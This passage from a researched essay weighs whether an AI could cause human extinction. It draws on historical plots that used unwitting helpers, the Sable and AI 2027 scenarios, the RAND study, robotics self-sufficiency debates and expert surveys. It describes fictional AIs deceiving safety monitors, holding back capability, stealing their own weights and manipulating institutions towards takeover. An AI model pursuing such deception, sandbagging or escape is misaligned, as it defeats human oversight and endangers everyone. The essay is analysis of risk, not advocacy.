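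Prosecutors did not believe the women and argued that their behaviour at the airport showed they knew they had poison on their hands (Detrick, 2017). But in March 2019, after diplomatic pressure, prosecutors dropped the murder charge against Aisyah, and they withdrew Huong's the next month. Huong pleaded guilty to "causing injury" and went free in May, according to Oman Observer's *Vietnamese woman in Kim Jong Nam murder case freed*. The trial therefore ended without a verdict on whether the women knew about the poison.

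If the women's account is true, this is the clearest known example of people committing a murder without knowing it. The organisers needed two people who would touch a stranger's face for a few seconds, and they did not have to find anyone willing to kill. Police soon used airport camera footage to find the women, but by then the organisers had fled by plane, which an AI would not need to do.

The plot relied on deceit only for its last few seconds, however. Somebody who knew what the substance was had to make it, bring it to Malaysia and get it to the women, which a state with its own weapons and agents could arrange. The trick was also hard to repeat, because newspapers around the world reported the prank after Kim's death, and anyone who received a similar offer then had reason to be suspicious. If someone tried to kill everyone this way, all the deceived helpers would have to act before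 the first deaths revealed the purpose. This would rule out a long series of separate murders and favour a plan with a long delay between the errands and the harm, like the one with the vials.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union ratified a treaty banning biological weapons in 1975 but secretly kept developing them until the early 1990s. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines. The Federation of American Scientists gives estimates of the whole programme's workforce ranging from about 35,000 to more than 40,000.

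A presentation published by CISSM (2013), a security research centre at the University of Maryland, describes how the programme hid its purpose from its own staff. Each Biopreparat institute had an "open legend", which described its work as civilian. Some employees were told a "closed legend", in which the institute was developing defences against biological attack. Only a third group officially knew that the work was for offensive weapons. At Vector, an institute with 4,200 staff, this group had 30 members.

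Even senior people could be deceived at first. In 1974 the microbiologist Vladimir Pasechnik accepted an offer to run his own laboratory, with an unlimited budget and 400 of the best scientists. He realised that he was helping to make weapons only after the laboratory was running, according to his obituary in The Guardian (2001).

This kind of restriction makes a secret much easier to keep. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows the truth has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing it to outsiders each year, independently of the others. If 30 people know, the chance of at least one leak in 18 years is about 42 per cent. If all 4,200 employees knew, a leak would be practically certain.

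But official clearances are a poor measure of what people had worked out. Igor Domaradski, a senior scientist in the programme, said that only a baby could have failed to understand what the work was for. Zilinskas (2016) adds in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that military scientists let secrets slip to Biopreparat colleagues while working or relaxing with them. If Domaradski was right, many employees guessed the purpose of their work and kept quiet about it.

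The KGB, the Soviet security service, had two departments in every institute of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Scientists at the military institutes heard that the United States was also developing biological weapons and that their job was to defend the motherland. The KGB never showed Biopreparat's scientists any evidence for this claim, but an American deception campaign had accidentally helped to make it believable. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of a book by Milton Leitenberg and Zilinskas, describes how the campaign falsely implied in the late 1960s that the United States had a secret programme.

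Senior insiders eventually exposed the programme. Pasechnik defected in October 1989, and Biopreparat's deputy director, Ken Alibek, followed in 1992. The British and American governments protested privately in May 1990, but Soviet leaders denied everything, and Boris Yeltsin did not order the work to stop until 1992.

The Soviet case suggests an easier route for an AI than Aum does in one respect, because it shows that tens of thousands of ordinary, sane people will work for years on weapons of mass killing if an institution gives them a salary and a patriotic reason. An AI that could influence such an institution would not have to recruit people one by one. It might only have to convince a government that a rival had begun a similar programme.

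The same employees would not have helped with a plan to end humanity if they had understood its purpose. They thought they were protecting their country, and their leaders wanted a country to rule. A state can also enforce silence through means such as arrest, which an AI working in secret could not use without first gaining control of the people who make arrests.

### People who already want humanity to end

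Some people would help without being persuaded or deceived. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat* lists apocalyptic belief, the view that humanity is a plague on nature, and the wish to end suffering as possible motives for destroying humanity. It gives the example of RISE, a small group in 1970s Chicago that planned to kill most of humanity and repopulate the world with its own members, but two recruits told the police.

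Plans of that sort need not aim at human extinction. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* distinguishes four aims: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, starting a worldwide war, and causing human extinction. Someone who hates industrial society may want to destroy civilisation but be horrified by extinction. RISE and Aum both expected to be among the survivors, so they would have sided with an AI seeking human extinction only until they learned its goal.

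In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. PJ Media's *The Killers Who Are Doing You a Favor* (2025), a hostile opinion column, says he objected to being born without his consent. This is an anti-natalist complaint, although most anti-natalists reject violence. The explosion killed him and injured four other people, but the clinic's stored embryos survived. Prosecutors later charged a second man, who shared the bomber's views, with supplying materials for the bomb.

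The bombing shows that such beliefs can lead someone to violence, and that a person who holds them can find help. But one man with a bomb is far from threatening humanity, and this one did not destroy what was inside the building he attacked.

Nobody knows how many people would help to end humanity if they could. Researchers have collected examples of people who said they wanted to, but the philosopher Simon Knutsson pointed out that such a list leaves out anyone who kept quiet. It may also include many people who were boasting or in despair and would never have acted.

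A calculation with made-up figures shows why people's skills matter as much as their numbers. If one person in 10 million wanted human extinction and would act on it, there would be about 800 such people worldwide. If the plan also required a skill that one person in 10,000 has, and the wish and the skill were unrelated, the expected number of people with both would be 0.08, so there would probably be nobody. An AI that could supply the skill might be able to use any of the 800.

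An AI would still have to find these people before the police did, and the posts that revealed their views to it would also reveal them to investigators. These recruits would probably be less likely to report an approach than the strangers in the earlier example, but some might be as unreliable as Chail, who told a police officer why he had come to Windsor.

*Who would destroy the world?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016) asks readers to compare a world where nearly everyone has access to many weapons that could destroy it with one where a quarter of the population has access to a single such weapon. Which world is safer depends on who the people are, although the second seems safer. Part of humanity's protection so far has been that the few people who might want to destroy it have lacked the means. A superintelligence that wanted to destroy humanity would remove some of that protection,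 even if it recruited none of those people, because it would have both the wish and the skill.

### How an AI organiser would differ

Aum's leaders had to choose between keeping their secret and finding competent people. A superintelligence would largely escape this problem, because it could give any helper expert advice without letting anyone else in on the secret. It could also judge failures more honestly than a virologist defending his rank, and it would have no internal power struggles. These large advantages make the failures of past plots a less reliable guide to what an AI could do.

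Advice does not replace hands-on skill, however. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, the biosecurity researcher said that much laboratory skill comes from experience and is hard to put into words. Vector recruited leading virologists and had experienced weapons scientists train them, but the virologists still needed about five years to learn the work. American scientists who had started without such teachers told her it took them about two decades.

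These people learned from other people. An AI that watched through a camera and corrected each step might teach much faster, and one that controlled capable robots might need few human helpers. But nobody has shown how much time this would save, and the helpers would still need premises, supplies and secrecy.

Danzig and colleagues were especially worried about terrorists backed by a government, because a government has a larger workforce and can call on outside experts. Similarly, an AI that worked through a state, or through a large company with a legitimate reason to buy equipment, would avoid many of the problems that a hidden sect or a lone bomber has. But it would also work among more people who could recognise what it was doing, as Pasechnik eventually did.

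The historical record probably makes secrecy look harder than it is, because the plots we know about are those that failed, succeeded publicly or lost a defector. The absence of a plot that killed everyone also proves little, since nobody would be left to record it. But a plot that killed a tenth of humanity would have left billions of witnesses, and no secret group has come close to killing that many people. Aum's members were among the most determined mass killers on record, and after years of work their two deadliest attacks killed about 20 people in total.

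## Scenario studies of whether everyone could be killed

No plot in history has come close to killing everyone, so anyone asking whether an AI could do it has to reason about events that have never happened. Some writers describe a chain of events that ends with everyone dead. Others pick a method of killing and estimate how many people would survive it.

### The story of Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares told the best-known of these stories in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and SuperSummary's study guide to the book retells it in detail. A company called Galvanic trains an AI named Sable and runs it overnight on 200,000 chips to solve hard mathematical problems. Sable's way of thinking changes so much during the run that Galvanic's safety monitors no longer recognise dangerous thoughts. Sable realises that it could achieve more if it were free, and it deliberately adopts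 habits of thought that the next round of training will strengthen.

Sable could also prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, but it holds back. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes a passage explaining that a proof "would earn Sable more attention than it wants".

Galvanic's customers then run copies of Sable, which steal the model and set up an unmonitored copy elsewhere. After several months of gathering money and helpers, Sable starts to worry that someone will build a rival. It engineers a pandemic that causes cancer and lets it choose whom to save. A tenth of humanity dies in the first six months, and robots take over the dead people's jobs. Three years after leaving Galvanic's laboratory, Sable works out how to improve its own mind, becomes a superintelligence and invents microscopic machines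 that can build almost anything. It probably kills the last people directly, though they might instead die because its industry makes the Earth too hot.

Sable relies on people at every stage except the last.

| Stage | What people do | How Sable gets them to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Galvanic's engineers strengthen the habits that Sable has planted | Deceit |
| Release | Companies run copies of Sable on their own networks | It is a useful product |
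| Escape | Spies or blackmail victims may help it to steal the model and obtain chips | Deceit or threats |
| Money and influence | People front its social media accounts, and employers pay it for remote work | Friendship and deceit |
| Laboratories and robots | Researchers give it access to laboratories, and a go-between houses its robots in a barn | Bribes and funding, among other methods |
| Outbreak | A researcher works on the virus, and neighbours cause a distraction | A false promise of cures, and a dare from an AI cult |
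| Pandemic | Governments and companies give it every available chip, and survivors keep the power on | They need the cures |
| Extinction | Nothing | It no longer needs anyone |

Nobody in the story knowingly helps end humanity. Some of the most valuable help comes from institutions doing their ordinary work, such as training a model, buying it or looking for a cure. Secret errands matter less here than in Yudkowsky's earlier example of the vials.

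The pandemic doesn't cause extinction, and Sable doesn't intend it to, because Sable still needs human workers. Sable can kill everyone and survive without people only after it invents the microscopic machines, which nobody knows how to build. A reader who doubts that such machines are possible can accept the scenario up to the pandemic and still expect survivors.

### The extinction ending of *AI 2027*

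*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a more public path to extinction. An American company's most capable AI, Agent-4, has goals its makers did not want, and the company's researchers find signs of this and report them in a memo. A whistleblower leaks the memo to a newspaper, Congress issues subpoenas and foreign leaders demand a pause. But a Chinese rival is only two months behind, and a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the system.

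Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4. Within months, Agent-5 is a trusted adviser to most senior officials. It persuades the American armed forces that China is building terrifying weapons, while Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. Both countries set up special zones for new factories, and people who have lost their jobs move there for very high salaries. Agent-5 directs their work in detail through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of 2028 the factories are producing a million robots a month.

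The American and Chinese AI systems secretly agree to share power, and their governments accept a joint successor as part of a peace deal. By 2030 the robot economy hardly needs people, who occupy land it could use. The AI kills most of them with biological weapons and sends drones after survivors in bunkers and submarines.

This version needs very little secret recruitment, because people openly take jobs building the robots that will replace them. Kokotajlo and colleagues avoid claiming that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything. Agent-5 mostly does "ordinary corporate politics and ordinary lobbying", and they think the story would work even if Agent-5 were no better at this than a typical corporate lobbyist. This is easier to believe than a plot that depends on deceiving large numbers of strangers, because the persuasion trials had only a weak effect on what people were willing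 to do. But it requires governments to hand over their armed forces and much of their industry to a system that some of their own experts distrust.

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that the biological attack is far from certain to succeed. He asks what would happen if the defenders had very powerful AI too. In an online discussion, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo replied that in this ending humanity never learns how to make AI loyal to people. If he is right, the AI systems that might detect or treat the disease would be on the attacker's side. If even a few capable systems were loyal to people, a surprise attack on everyone would be much harder.

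### Why a vivid story is weak evidence of likelihood

A story can refute the claim that an AI has no conceivable way to cause extinction. It can also show what a plan depends on, such as the need for workers in the Sable story. But we can't use it to estimate how likely the events are.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that their story is not a prediction. In *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, they write that each choice in a plot may seem plausible, but the whole path soon becomes very unlikely. They explain in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* that they chose "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario". They could instead have had Sable become a superintelligence at once. They are confident only about the ending, because they think many different paths lead to it.

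An invented example shows when this argument works. Suppose there are 100 possible paths to extinction, each with a 2 per cent chance of succeeding, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

or 87 per cent, although any particular path would almost certainly fail. But suppose that every path also requires the AI to survive without people, and that there is only a 10 per cent chance it can. The chance of extinction by any of them is then at most 10 per cent, however many paths there are. A critic who finds a flaw in one episode of the Sable story has therefore achieved little, but a critic who finds a weakness in something that every path needs has achieved a lot.

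Yudkowsky and Soares compare a conflict between humanity and a superintelligent AI to a game against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. People can predict that Stockfish will win without being able to predict its moves. The comparison is fair about the moves, but chess gives both players equal pieces. A grandmaster who began a queen ahead would expect to beat Stockfish. In the real conflict, people would start with the power stations, the armies and the ability to do physical work, while the AI would start with a better mind. We know from thousands of games how much a queen is worth against a stronger player, but nobody has the experience to judge how much people's advantages would be worth against a superintelligence.

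In *Why did you pick this setup?*, Yudkowsky and Soares invite unconvinced readers to write an equally detailed story that ends well. They say such stories tend to make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. The exercise is useful, but the difficulty of writing such a story doesn't make a good outcome more or less likely. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticise the book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Their title points to a real difficulty, because if the details of a story don't matter, nobody can refute its conclusion by refuting the details.

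*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a largely negative review in The Argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, agrees that a superintelligence could probably kill us but says the book leaves several of its other premises undefended. A review in Lawfare says the book has not settled whether a misaligned AI would succeed against humanity.

### RAND's attempt to find a way to kill everyone

The RAND study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, 2025) examined whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. Michael Vermeer described the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The researchers' hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too spread out. They began by testing it against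 the physical threats of nuclear war, disease and climate change.

Vermeer and his colleagues thought that some people would most likely survive even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads held by the nine nuclear powers. There are too few warheads to hit everyone directly or to contaminate all of the world's farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

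They considered disease a plausible way to cause extinction. They thought an AI could probably help create and spread diseases that would kill nearly everyone who caught them. The main obstacle is that some communities would cut themselves off as soon as they understood the danger, so the AI would have to reach them some other way.

Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, even if an AI sped it up, because people could move towards the poles. But industry can make greenhouse gases much more powerful than carbon dioxide. Vermeer and his colleagues calculated that a quantity of these gases smaller than the world's yearly output of plastic could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. An AI would have to get all of it produced without international monitors stopping the work, which would involve far more people than the errand with the vials.

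Vermeer concluded that killing everyone would be very hard but not impossible, and that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. He opposed halting AI development because people would lose its benefits. He preferred measures that would help regardless of what caused a disaster, such as reducing nuclear arsenals and improving pandemic surveillance.

#### How many people would survive

The number of survivors is the world's population multiplied by the share of people who do not die. If the population is 8 billion and a fraction f of them die,

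survivors = 8,000,000,000 × (1 − f)

| Share of people killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 99% | 80 million |
| 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 |
| 99.999999% | 80 |
| 99.99999999% | Fewer than one, on average |

A disaster that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave about as many as live in a large city. Vermeer wrote that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. By that standard, even a disaster that killed 99.9999 per cent of us might not cause extinction.

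The last few people are also the hardest to kill, because they are likely to be the most isolated. Suppose a disease kills everyone it reaches, but one person in 100,000 is on a remote island, at a polar base or in a sealed bunker. About 80,000 people would survive, and making the disease deadlier would not change that number. The AI would need a second method to reach them. In *AI 2027* that method is drones, and in the Sable story it would be the superintelligence's industry.

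#### The four things an AI would need

Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI would fail unless it had all of the following:

- an objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people.

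These requirements overlap closely with the seven steps. The third confirms that human intermediaries are essential, even though this study began with the weapons. The fourth applies even to a system that does not care whether it outlives us, because Vermeer and his colleagues expected some people to survive the collapse of society. Someone or something would still have to kill those survivors, and a system that stopped when the power stations failed could not do so.

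Vermeer thought it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. The study is therefore less reassuring than its sceptical tone suggests. It gives strong reasons to think that causing extinction requires much more than causing a catastrophe, but the researchers could not show that a sufficiently capable system would be unable to do it.

#### Official assessments of AI and biology

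Official reviews usually assess whether AI makes a biological attack easier, which is a narrower question than whether an attack could kill everyone. The US National Academies concluded in March 2025 that the AI tools then available could not design an entirely new virus, partly because too little suitable training data existed. The *International AI Safety Report*, a government-backed review by independent experts, reported in February 2026 that several companies had added safeguards to new models during 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

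Both conclusions concern systems much weaker than a superintelligence, so they provide little evidence about the limits of what AI could eventually do. They are also better evidence about the risk of a terrible epidemic than about the risk of extinction, because more people might become able to attempt an attack without any of them being able to reach the last 80,000 survivors.

### Taking control first

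The arithmetic above assumes that the AI has to kill nearly everyone in one campaign, before people can respond. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns on such risks, rejects that assumption in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It argues that an AI would first take control of humanity, which requires far fewer deaths. For example, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after Germany bombed Rotterdam and killed about 1,150 people, or about one in every 8,000 inhabitants of the country.

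The Observatory argues that an AI with lasting control could cause human extinction by any means and over any length of time. It could order some people to kill others, or hire people to make weapons under a false pretext. RAND's disease scenario required many capable robots, but the Observatory thinks the AI could have people do the same work and pay them with money stolen from hacked banks.

Survivors' chances of staying hidden fall sharply over time. Suppose 1,000 groups are in hiding and a system that controls the planet has a 10 per cent chance of finding each group in any given year. About five groups would remain after 50 years, and probably none after a century. The system might not need to kill anyone. If it prevented all births, humanity would die out within about 120 years.

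The example of Rotterdam is less persuasive. The Dutch surrendered to an army already in their country, and they expected most people to survive the occupation. People who believed that surrender meant death for everyone would have much less reason to give up. An AI that wanted a quick surrender would therefore have to hide its final aim, as the AI does in *AI 2027*, where people think they have solved the alignment problem.

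A commenter on the reply complained that it changed the question, since RAND had set out to examine ways of causing extinction, not ways of taking power. The Observatory answered that control makes killing everyone easier, which is surely true. But taking control first makes the sixth step easier only by making the earlier ones harder. The system must win permanent control of the planet and then still want to kill people who no longer threaten it, even though it might gain almost nothing by doing so.

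### Institutions that resist

The computer scientist Toby Walsh objects that intelligence is not the same as power. The cleverest person in a government ministry rarely runs it, and becoming twice as clever would not put them in charge. Even an AI with the best possible plan would need other people's cooperation, such as approval for purchases, and institutions and individuals resist plans they dislike.

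Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* that closing the obvious routes would almost surely fail. Even if governments secured every laboratory and the whole internet, a superintelligence would find some other route, such as starting a religion or buying robots. They add that any channel a system can use to do good can also be used to do harm. For example, an AI that gives medical advice to millions of people can give some of them bad advice.

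This is a good argument against relying on a single safeguard. It is less convincing as a reason to think safeguards make no difference, because each route they close could make the plan slower, more expensive and easier to notice. In the July 2026 attack on a software project, one alert student and a cautious maintainer were enough to stop Mythos 5. A superintelligence would not make that agent's mistakes, but a plan that took years would give many more people a chance to notice something.

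Defenders can also point out that institutions do resist in *AI 2027*, but fail because they fear a rival more than they fear the AI. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) recalls a second ending by Kokotajlo and colleagues, which starts from the same committee and in which the company shuts Agent-4 down. So even Kokotajlo and colleagues think that a few votes could change the outcome if they come before the system is in charge. Walsh's objection is strongest in that early period and much weaker once officials trust the system's advice, because the institutions' power then works in the system's favour.

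The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) in September, after a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic told Cooper that humanity might be gone within five years. Marcus doubts that machines will try to take over any time soon. He argues that even if they were superintelligent and had a motive, someone would still have to explain how that would lead to the death of every human being, and he has never seen a sophisticated explanation. He considers the Sable story the best attempt so far, but finds it unconvincing.

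Marcus also thinks that people who predict extinction underestimate humanity and know nothing about how wars work. The journalist Josh Marshall agreed in *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) that most AI insiders who expect a disaster know little about the fields it would come from.

The RAND study is a better answer to Marcus than the usual reply, which is that a superintelligence would think of something we can't, just as Stockfish does. That reply may be true, but it gives him no explanation to examine, and it could be used to defend almost any claim about what such a system might achieve. RAND has studied war since the 1940s, and its researchers began as sceptics but still could not rule out extinction by disease or deliberate heating of the planet. They also agreed with Marcus that killing everyone is far harder than people tend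 to assume. His title concerns a deadline of 2030, which is much harder to defend than the general possibility because the AI would need physical control and the ability to survive without people.

### Running the machines without people

Researchers can study an AI's ability to survive without humans more directly than the other requirements, because engineers can observe how much work machines now need from people. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra and Lee debate when AI could do without us. Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI as one that could maintain itself and keep growing if every human died. It would need robots, factories and mines as well as computers.

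People currently do the work that supplies and maintains data centres. They run and repair power stations, mine quartz, refine it into silicon and make chips from it. The journalist Timothy B. Lee adds jobs that are easy to forget, such as climbing poles to replace fibre-optic cables or squeezing through crawl spaces to connect them. These jobs are spread around the world, so if a data centre needs a metal from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine.

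Much of the necessary knowledge is also missing from books. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but their machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know unwritten details, such as which settings keep a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies have a strong reason to train AI on this knowledge, since chip production can't keep up with demand. She also expects more capable systems to learn unfamiliar jobs quickly by trial and error.

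An AI might not need to be fully self-sufficient when it killed everyone. It could run on existing equipment for a while, as long as it could maintain electricity and cooling. If a tenth of its chips failed each year, about 35 per cent would still work after ten years and 12 per cent after twenty. In that time, it would have to learn to make new chips with whatever robots it already had.

#### What better robots would change

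Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about how soon robots could replace human hands. Factories already produce thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but they are not yet very useful. Cotra suspects their main weakness is software, which would improve as AI does. Lee thinks their bodies are also far behind ours. Human hands have many touch sensors, can move very precisely, and heal when cut.

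He also worries about reliability. A small group of robots that each broke down every week could still be useful if they constantly repaired one another. But 10 million such robots would need 10 million repairs a week, and the robots doing the repairs would break down too.

Production could grow quickly if such problems were solved. For example, if factories made 10,000 adequate robots in the first year and doubled production every year, they would have made about 10 million in total after ten years and about 160 million after fourteen. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype with human abilities to 100 million or more affordable robots, and he does not think that prototype exists. As a warning, he mentions delivery robots he saw on a university campus. They seemed to work well and to be about to spread everywhere, but six years later they had not.

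Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years, with a median estimate of fifty years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens. They disagree partly about a route that needs no humanoid robots. Cotra thinks a superintelligence might direct laboratory work to make tiny self-copying machines, perhaps based on biology. Lee accepts that a sufficiently clever AI would probably work something out, but he thinks it could take decades. Both Yudkowsky's vials and the end of the Sable story depend on this technology, so people who think a superintelligence could invent it in a week will find extinction much more plausible than people who expect years of experiments.

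An AI could depend on people and still rule them. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which an AI makes the decisions and people with cameras and earpieces do the remaining manual work. Lee thinks this could be technically possible at least a decade before AI becomes fully self-sufficient, though he hopes people would refuse. Cotra finds it plausible that the AI would need only thousands of people, along with millions of robots. Lee thinks it would need far more people, but is unsure whether that means millions or hundreds of millions. On either estimate, the AI could let most of humanity die, but if it killed the people who were left, the system would eventually stop working.

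## Surveys, forecasts and why experts disagree

Jacob Coxon resigned in early September 2026 after three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes him putting the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade and admitting that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

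Critics called such statements marketing. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and frightening claims can make a product look powerful. Such claims may also invite regulation that protects the biggest companies from competitors. Coxon replied in Axios' *Scoop* that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he no longer gained from a higher valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which weakens his reply a little.

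Hubinger still worked at Anthropic, so Coxon's answer doesn't apply to him. But a company that only wanted to impress investors could boast about its models without adding that it may not be able to control the next ones. The worry is also older than the share sales. Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that AI researchers had already given similar figures in a 2022 survey.

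The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks these people are wrong, even if they are sincere. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, because their abilities are too uneven. He thinks the danger comes from one narrow type of agent, which runs for days without supervision, has hacking tools and lacks the usual safety limits. He argues that companies could stop building it and lose almost no revenue. He guesses that they keep building it because of a Silicon Valley ideology in which superintelligence will either save the world or destroy it.

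Newport's description fits the July 2026 attacks well, but it is weaker as a reason to dismiss the larger worry. It relies on a limit to these systems' abilities that nobody has located, and he says that companies are rushing to make such agents more powerful.

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) mentions two researchers who gave higher figures than Hubinger's. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of human extinction at about 50 per cent but gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These are estimates of different things, so we can't average or even rank them.

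### From takeover to extinction

Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He warned of a high risk of AI takeover within three years (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*) and put the risk for the next year alone at about 10 per cent (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). His three-year figure was near 50 per cent, but it assumed that AI companies took no proactive steps (EconoTimes 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*).

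He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems with their own goals "call the shots" and that nobody, not even an American president, could stop them. Wells (2026) quotes him in *Driverless* as thinking it "reasonably likely many people would die" during or soon after the takeover. This is a forecast of disempowerment, probably with mass death, and it leaves open whether anyone survives.

Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a takeover would lead to extinction about 25 per cent of the time. On that estimate, a 10 per cent chance of takeover would mean roughly a 2.5 per cent chance of extinction, and a 50 per cent chance would mean roughly 12.5 per cent. Christiano did not make this calculation. Greenblatt counted any extinction that a takeover caused within 300 years, so these figures are not the chance that everyone would be dead by 2030.

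Christiano's short deadline depends on his forecast of AI capability. In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives a one in three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nothing slows development. Someone who expects that system in 2050 could agree with everything else he says and still give a tiny probability for the next three years.

### Asking AI researchers

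Individual warnings come from people who chose to speak, so a survey should give a more balanced picture. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts ran the best-known one, surveying 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). One version of their question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this version, with a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent.

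The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very large numbers, and neither figure describes a view that most researchers share. For example, five people who answered 0, 1, 5, 10 and 65 per cent would produce the same median and mean.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recalls headlines that said researchers saw a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity. The survey question actually combined extinction with disempowerment, so a respondent who expected everyone to live on under the control of machines could have answered 50 per cent. This version of the question also set no deadline.

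The wording affected other answers too. Respondents gave an even chance that by 2047 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about machines being able to take over every occupation, the date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view and formed one based on the question they saw.

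The 2022 survey had a similar problem. The typical respondent put the chance of AI causing extinction or something comparable at 5 per cent, but the figure rose to 10 per cent when the question mentioned humans losing control of AI. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause this, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. This looks like the conjunction fallacy that Yudkowsky warned about.

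Most of the researchers AI Impacts invited to its 2023 survey did not reply, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. AI Impacts argues in its FAQ that critics have underestimated how robust the method is. The group ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 it still listed the results as coming soon.

Even with these faults, the survey is good evidence that the worry extends beyond a few activists. Depending on how the question was worded, 38 to 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Nearly half of those who expected AI to do more good than harm still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome.

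Two newer surveys show how much the answer depends on who is asked. In February 2026, 59 people attending a meeting on existential risk gave a median probability of 25 per cent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers from 5 to 95 per cent, according to *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*. The organisers acknowledged that people who work on a danger have usually already concluded that it is serious. In the other survey, the audience at a public event at Harvard answered almost the same question as the AI researchers had. The audience's median before the event began was around 50 per cent, about ten times the researchers' median, but people who go to an evening event about AI and extinction are not a representative sample of the public.

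The February survey is more informative about the gap between extinction and permanent disempowerment. One respondent put extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another considered full extinction "fairly hard" and expected most of the danger to come from indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed.

### Asking forecasters

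Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about events a few months or years away. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which they debated the century's main dangers with experts on them. The Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the tournament, which ran from June to October, before the release of ChatGPT.

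The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent, about an eighth as much. Individual answers varied far more. Leaving out seven people who answered zero, the middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from roughly one in a million to 37 per cent.

The organisers encouraged participants to persuade one another, but one participant later wrote that their group barely argued. The background reading may also have distorted participants' forecasts. It listed seven earlier forecasts and survey results on AI, four of which were exactly 5 per cent, and people who are unsure of a number tend to stay near one they have just seen.

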